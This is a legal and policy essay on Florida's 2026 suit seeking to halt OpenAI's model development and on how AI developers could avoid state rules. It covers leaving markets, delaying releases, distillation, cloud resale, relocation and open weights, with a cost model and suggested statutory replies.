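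Florida has tried to reach training without any condition on sale. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, in the circuit court of Highlands County. The suit relies on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and on public nuisance, a doctrine that lets a state act against conduct that harms the public. In the *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General, 2026), Uthmeier asked the court to stop the alleged practices in Florida and end the nuisance. A federal judge later sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

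On September 28 Uthmeier asked for much more. *Florida Attorney General Seeks Halt to OpenAI Development* (Rohrer, 2026) lists five orders he wants while the case continues. Four concern ChatGPT as a product and would require OpenAI to keep minors off it, stop it from soliciting engagement, stop giving it human attributes, and stop advertising it as safe, accurate or reliable. The fifth would bar OpenAI from developing AI models without independent safety mechanisms.

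OpenAI could meet most of the product orders in Florida alone, for example by checking the ages of users there. It couldn't limit the order on development to Florida, because it doesn't train a separate model for the state. It also couldn't escape that order by leaving Florida, whereas a market-access rule always gives a company the option of leaving, and courts have relied on that option when upholding such rules.

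Derek Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News in *Can states try to regulate AI technology?* (2026) that the attorney general has broad standing under the state's consumer protection laws. He compared the case to other states' suits against social media companies. Standing lets Uthmeier sue, but it doesn't settle how much a court may order. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Alabama could not punish a carmaker to change its lawful conduct in other states. An order stopping OpenAI's training in California or Texas would face much the same objection.

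The nuisance claim is Florida's best answer because it depends on danger to Floridians rather than on where OpenAI trains. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), citing Ars Technica, quotes the motion as calling OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man." States have stopped dangers from across a border before, as in 1907, when the Supreme Court sided with Georgia against two Tennessee copper companies whose fumes were destroying Georgia's forests. But Georgia sued over existing damage, and it did so in the Supreme Court, which can decide between states, whereas Florida is asking one of its own trial courts to prevent a disaster that may never happen.

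Florida also argues that OpenAI has endorsed outside control. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes the motion's claim that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." The motion cites Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, who said in September that he did not think the company was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. By then, OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models until it had more safeguards. But its spokesperson told Walker and Lotz that the company wants policies for the entire industry, "not just one company." An order against OpenAI alone would let its rivals keep training.

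Uthmeier could have asked the court to keep new OpenAI models out of Florida until an independent laboratory had tested them. That order would have left OpenAI free to train in other states and would have been much easier to defend. Florida has about 7% of the country's population, so OpenAI would have had a strong reason to arrange the tests.

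## How a developer could avoid a state's rules

A developer can avoid a market-access rule by leaving the state's market, which would not free it from the order Florida wants against OpenAI. Several online services have left states whose laws they disliked. A developer can also try to keep its customers in a state while arranging its business so that the law's wording doesn't cover it, for example by selling through another company.

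### Leaving a state or holding a model back

Pornhub has blocked access in much of the United States over laws that require it to check visitors' ages. It blocked Texans in March 2024, after a federal appeals court let the state's requirement stand (The Texas Tribune, 2024). By early 2025, people in at least 17 states could not use it, according to 404 Media's *Pornhub Is Now Blocked In Almost All of the U.S. South*. In Britain, its parent company, Aylo, followed the law for six months, then announced that it would block anyone who had not verified their age by February 2, 2026, according to 404 Media's *Many UK Users Soon Won't Be Able to Access Pornhub*. Some users get around such blocks. Reason noted that Texans' searches for tools that hide a device's location rose greatly after Pornhub left.

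Bluesky, a small social network, blocked everyone in Mississippi on August 22, 2025 because the state's law required it to verify every user's age. The company said age checks needed costly infrastructure and constant monitoring, which could overwhelm a small company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bluesky’s Mississippi Exit Highlights Cost of Age Verification* (2025). But in September it agreed to check ages in South Dakota and Wyoming (EFF, 2025). Mississippi has nearly twice as many people as those two states combined, so the laws' requirements probably mattered more to Bluesky than the size of the market. In December it restored access for adults in Mississippi but continued to block minors, according to Mississippi Today's *Bluesky social media app restores access for adult Mississippians* (2025).

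Small AI companies have made similar choices. In 2025, Illinois and Nevada banned the use of AI to treat mental health, which leaves a company whose only product is AI therapy with little to sell there. The app Ash Therapy now blocks users in Illinois, according to the think tank AEI. The makers of other apps told reporters they were changing nothing (Fortune, 2025).

The best evidence on the largest developers comes from Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report by the research group GovAI, covers 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the European Union and 7% in Britain, relative to the United States. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU. The report tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mostly data protection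 law and especially the rules on training with personal data. GovAI inferred these reasons from public sources, and a company may prefer to blame a regulator for a product that wasn't ready. CEPA reports that many European policymakers suspected companies of slowing their releases to make a political point.

The delays became rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 none of the four companies held a publicly released model back from either market. The European Union could not yet enforce its AI Act against these models, so the figures don't show how developers will respond to that law. But they suggest that large developers give up a large market less often than they hold back a single product until the law is clearer.

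OpenAI left the Italian market in 2023, disabling ChatGPT there almost immediately after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data (Fortune, 2023). It returned within weeks after promising changes, including a form that let people across the EU refuse to have their data used for training (IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*). Italy's order therefore changed what OpenAI offered in other EU countries, probably because they had the same privacy law and could have made the same demand.

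A state can do little to stop a company from leaving. Minnesota barred drug manufacturers from withdrawing products to avoid its price limit, but the Eighth Circuit ruled against the law that contained the ban. A state can make staying cheaper, for instance by accepting an audit that the developer has already done for Illinois.

### When leaving becomes rational

A fictional developer shows how much a rule would have to cost before it left. The assumptions are as follows:

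- The developer earns $10 billion a year from American customers, 12% of it ($1.2 billion) in one state.
- It keeps half of each dollar after paying to serve customers. This margin ignores the cost of training, which the developer would not save by leaving one state. The state is therefore worth $600 million a year (R).
- An audit costs $20 million a year and covers the whole company. Separate safety procedures for the state would cost another $5 million.
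- A rule on pretraining makes models worse. If the developer sold the compliant model everywhere, it would lose 30% of its sales in other states. If it sold that model only in the state, it would need a second pretraining run every year, at $1 billion.
- A testing rule delays the one new model the developer releases each year by six months. It sells the old model in the meantime and loses a quarter of its sales wherever the new one is missing. Keeping the old model running for one state costs $10 million.
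- The developer obeys the law if it stays, and leaving costs it no sales in other states.

| Rule | u | c | s | c + s | What the developer does (R = 600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | 20 | 20 | 5 | 25 | Complies everywhere |
| Different pretraining | 1,320 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Leaves the state |
| Six-month delay | 625 | 75 | 10 | 85 | Releases the new model late in that state only |

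*Amounts in millions of dollars a year. As before, u is the cost of complying everywhere, c of complying in the state alone, and s of keeping two versions.*

The audit would drive the developer out only if the state made up less than 0.4% of the developer's American sales, about New Hampshire's share of the US population. Several small states that each demanded a separate audit could therefore lose the developer, but they could avoid this by accepting the same audit.

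Under the pretraining rule, it is rational for the developer to leave the state, because the second training run costs $400 million more than the state is worth to it. The developer would stay if the state accounted for 20% of its sales, or if it could halve the yearly cost by using each state-specific model for two years. With the two-year option, customers in the state would have an older model than everyone else for much of the time.

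The delay does not make it rational to leave the state's market. Even if the developer sold nothing in the state for six months, it would lose $300 million in sales but keep the other $300 million. If it released a new model every six months, the state would always be one model behind, and the lost sales would double to $150 million a year.

Suppose two more states, with 6% and 4% of sales, adopt identical rules. The three states together are worth $1.1 billion a year. One special model can serve all of them, so the developer pays $1 billion for the second run and keeps selling there. It still does not sell that model everywhere, because the lost sales in the other 47 states would cost $1.17 billion. If the three states required three different kinds of pretraining, the developer would stop selling in at least two of them. The audit still costs $20 million if all three accept the same report,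 and up to $60 million if they don't.

Business customers also make leaving more expensive. A bank with branches in every state would rather not buy one AI system for most of its staff and another for the rest. If half the developer's revenue comes from such companies, spread across the states like its other sales, their spending outside the state is worth $2.2 billion a year. If about 18% of them moved to a rival because the developer had left, it would lose another $400 million, and the second run would be worth paying for even to stay in the first state.

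These guesses heavily affect the result for the pretraining rule, but not for the audit. Even with a margin of only 10%, the state would be worth six times the cost of the audit.

### Moving headquarters or data centers

A developer that moved its headquarters out of California would lose staff who didn't want to move, and it would still have to follow any rule that applies because it has customers in the state. SB 53 as worded would also still apply, because it has no territorial clause. The move would help most with a model used only inside the company, since California could no longer regulate the developer as a local business. It would also help a developer threatened with a state rule about local data centers, but most of the largest data centers are already outside the three states with frontier AI laws.

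Moving worked much better for OpenAI in Europe. Under EU privacy law, the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment takes the lead on its cross-border data processing. OpenAI had no European establishment when it launched ChatGPT. It told the Court of Rome (2026) that it founded an Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023, and that Ireland's regulator recognized the subsidiary as its establishment on February 15, 2024. Italy opened its case before that recognition but imposed its €15 million fine afterward, in November 2024. In March 2026 the court annulled the fine because Italy had lost the right to decide the case. According to PPC Land, the court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

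In *Establish, Then Escape*, Christakis and Monga (2026) find the court's reasoning unpersuasive. They warn that other companies could copy the sequence, and they doubt that Ireland can punish what OpenAI did before the subsidiary existed. A single judge decided the case, and Italy could still appeal.

In the United States, a developer could not easily escape a state's case by moving its headquarters. No law requires New York to hand a case to Texas because the developer has moved there. A legislature worried about this could specify that a later move does not end a case over earlier conduct.

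### Training in one company and selling in another

Suppose a developer puts its researchers and training in a Texas company that has no customers or revenue of its own, and sells the models in New York through a sister company that has never trained one.

All three frontier laws address part of this by counting the revenue of a developer's affiliates toward the $500 million threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines an affiliate as a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. The Texas company is therefore a large frontier developer even though it earns nothing.

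The affiliate rule only determines the developer's size. The duties still fall on whoever trained the model, and the transparency report is due only when that person makes the model available to a "third party". The Texas company could argue that its sister company is not a third party and that it has never deployed anything itself. That argument is weaker in New York and Illinois, because New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a "person" to include a group acting in concert, and the Illinois General Assembly used the same words. A court there could therefore treat the two companies as one developer that both trained and sold the model. California's SB 53 has no such definition, but the state could add one in a single line.

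Both states also set a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who deploys or operates a large frontier model there without a current filing. That wording could cover the sales company, although neither state defines a "large frontier model" and the developer is the one required to file.

The two companies would need separate owners to avoid the affiliate rule entirely. The developer would then depend on an independent company for all its sales, which is a large sacrifice to avoid an audit. No leading American developer seems to have split itself up for this purpose. A minority investor without control is not an affiliate, so a startup does not become a large developer just because a rich company has bought some of its shares.

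### Staying under the thresholds

The fictional developer would have to give up 95% of its American revenue to get below $500 million, which would make no sense. The revenue threshold mainly helps young companies that spend billions on research but sell little.

The computing threshold is easier to stay under. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each weight the model uses on each token (a word or part of one). DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so the models that fall under a fixed threshold will become more capable over time.

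Distillation widens the gap, because a small model can learn from one far above the threshold. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

Suppose a Texas developer trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses it only in its Texas offices. The developer uses the large model to generate millions of worked examples, trains a small model on them with 2 × 10^25 operations, and sells the small model to New Yorkers. The RAISE Act seems to cover neither model. The small model is not a frontier model, because the computing used to generate the examples does not appear to count as part of its training. The large model is a frontier model, but the developer has not trained, deployed or operated it in New York.

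Because the same developer trained the large model, SB 53's wording would require it to have a framework and to send California summaries of the risks from internal use, but not to produce a transparency report for the small model. The result may also change if the developer makes the small model by trimming the large one's weights and training it further, since all three definitions count the computing used to train a "preceding" model.

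Distillation is an inexpensive way to avoid a state's rules because developers already distill models to reduce running costs, and customers often accept slightly worse answers for a lower price. It wouldn't suit a developer that wants to sell its best model, but some developers may stop selling their best models anyway.

New York could restore the deleted words or extend its law to any developer that sells New Yorkers a model made with a frontier model's outputs. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year from January 2027, although only the legislature can make them. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models a company keeps in-house may still fall under the EU's AI Act.

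### Selling through a cloud company

A developer could also license its model to a cloud company and let that company deal with customers in the state. The frontier laws treat the license itself as deployment because it makes the model available to a third party for use. They make an exception when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, but that exception does not cover a cloud company that resells access.

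The developer has a better argument about where the deployment happens. If it hands the model over in Washington State and the cloud company runs it in Ohio, the developer could say it has deployed nothing in New York. New York would answer that the model is deployed there "in part" once New Yorkers can use it. The legislature could settle this by covering models that developers offer to New Yorkers "directly or through another company".

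A constitutionally safer response would be to regulate the cloud company, much as California's pork rule regulates the shop instead of the farm. New York could forbid cloud companies to offer New Yorkers a frontier model whose developer has not filed. The largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, can't easily abandon New York, so they would make filing a condition of their contracts with developers.

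Developers already treat their sales channels differently. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, people in the EU waited 71 days longer than Americans for the web app, but companies there could build the model into their own products from the first day. But using a cloud company to avoid the law would cost much more than complying. If the cloud company kept 20% of the fictional developer's $1.2 billion in sales, the developer would pay $240 million a year to avoid a $20 million audit.

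### Publishing the weights

Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it under the three frontier laws, since anyone can then copy the model. An American developer gains nothing by publishing, because it still has offices and other customers in the country and has given away a product it could have sold. A Chinese developer with no American assets is in a very different position.

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou trains a model using more than 10^26 operations and posts the weights online. A company in Albany downloads them and builds a customer service system. The model is now operating in New York, so the developer should have published a transparency report and, if it is a large developer, a framework. It publishes neither. New York can fine the developer only if it is large and a court accepts jurisdiction over it. Even then, the state would probably have as much trouble collecting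 the money as European regulators have had with Clearview.

New York could threaten to exclude the developer from its market, but that threat affects only what the developer itself sells. The state could try to block an app or paid access to the AI model. Italy has kept its ban on DeepSeek, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, but banning a company's service does not delete the copies of its weights that other people already run. The developer may also earn nothing from the company in Albany, in which case it loses nothing by being excluded from New York. In the model, R is then zero, so any rule with a cost gives the developer a reason to ignore the state.

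Not all Chinese companies are in this position. Alibaba sells other things to Americans, so it has more to lose from a judgment than a company that only publishes models. It might write a framework to protect that business.

A state has far more power over the people who use and host the weights. It could require cloud companies to test an open model before offering it to residents, and forbid local businesses to use an untested one for sensitive work. The three frontier laws do neither. But a host that tests the finished model still does not know how the developer trained it or protected it from theft, so it can't supply the records a framework or audit would produce. Local companies would also bear the cost, and many of them may have chosen an open model because it was cheap. A state can therefore influence whether its businesses use a Chinese model, but it has very little influence over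 how a Chinese developer makes one.

### Staying and not complying

A company can also stay in the state and ignore the rule. While Bluesky was blocking users in Mississippi, larger social networks kept operating there without the required age checks, according to the Mississippi Free Press. In IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, Gerke doubts that Illinois's maximum fine of $10,000 for AI therapy will deter companies, although some apps have left.

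The frontier laws have the same problem on a larger scale. If the fictional developer skipped three of Illinois's audits, it would save $60 million and risk $7 million in fines ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others). It would probably still hire the auditor, because business customers and investors would notice a skipped audit, but the fines alone would not be enough reason to.

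The obvious response would be to raise penalties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict a model's access to the market (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with $10 billion in revenue would not risk a $300 million fine to save $20 million.

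### Which strategies are most plausible

The ranking below is for a large American developer. It is based on whether companies have done something similar, what each option would cost and how much of the law it would avoid. For a Chinese developer that only publishes weights, ignoring the state would rank first.

| Rank | Strategy | Why it ranks here | Best reply in a statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delay or withhold one model | Large developers have done it repeatedly in Europe, though less often since | Short, predictable deadlines for approval |
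| 2 | Stay and comply poorly or not at all | Websites and therapy apps have done it, and state fines are low | Fines larger than the cost of complying |
| 3 | Sell distilled models and keep the large one internal | Cheap, and New York's law has a gap, but no developer is known to have used it for this | Cover models made with a frontier model's outputs |
| 4 | Leave the state | Small services have done it, but a large developer would need a very expensive rule | Identical rules in several states |
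| 5 | Sell only through a cloud company | Possible, but costs more than current duties | Put a duty on the cloud company |
| 6 | Move headquarters | Worked against Italy, but does not remove duties tied to customers | Attach duties to customers |
| 7 | Split training from sales | The affiliate rule defeats the simple version | Treat companies acting together as one |
| 8 | Publish the weights | Counts as deployment and gives away the product | Duties on hosts and business users |
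| 9 | Shrink below $500 million in revenue | Costs far more than any current duty | None needed |
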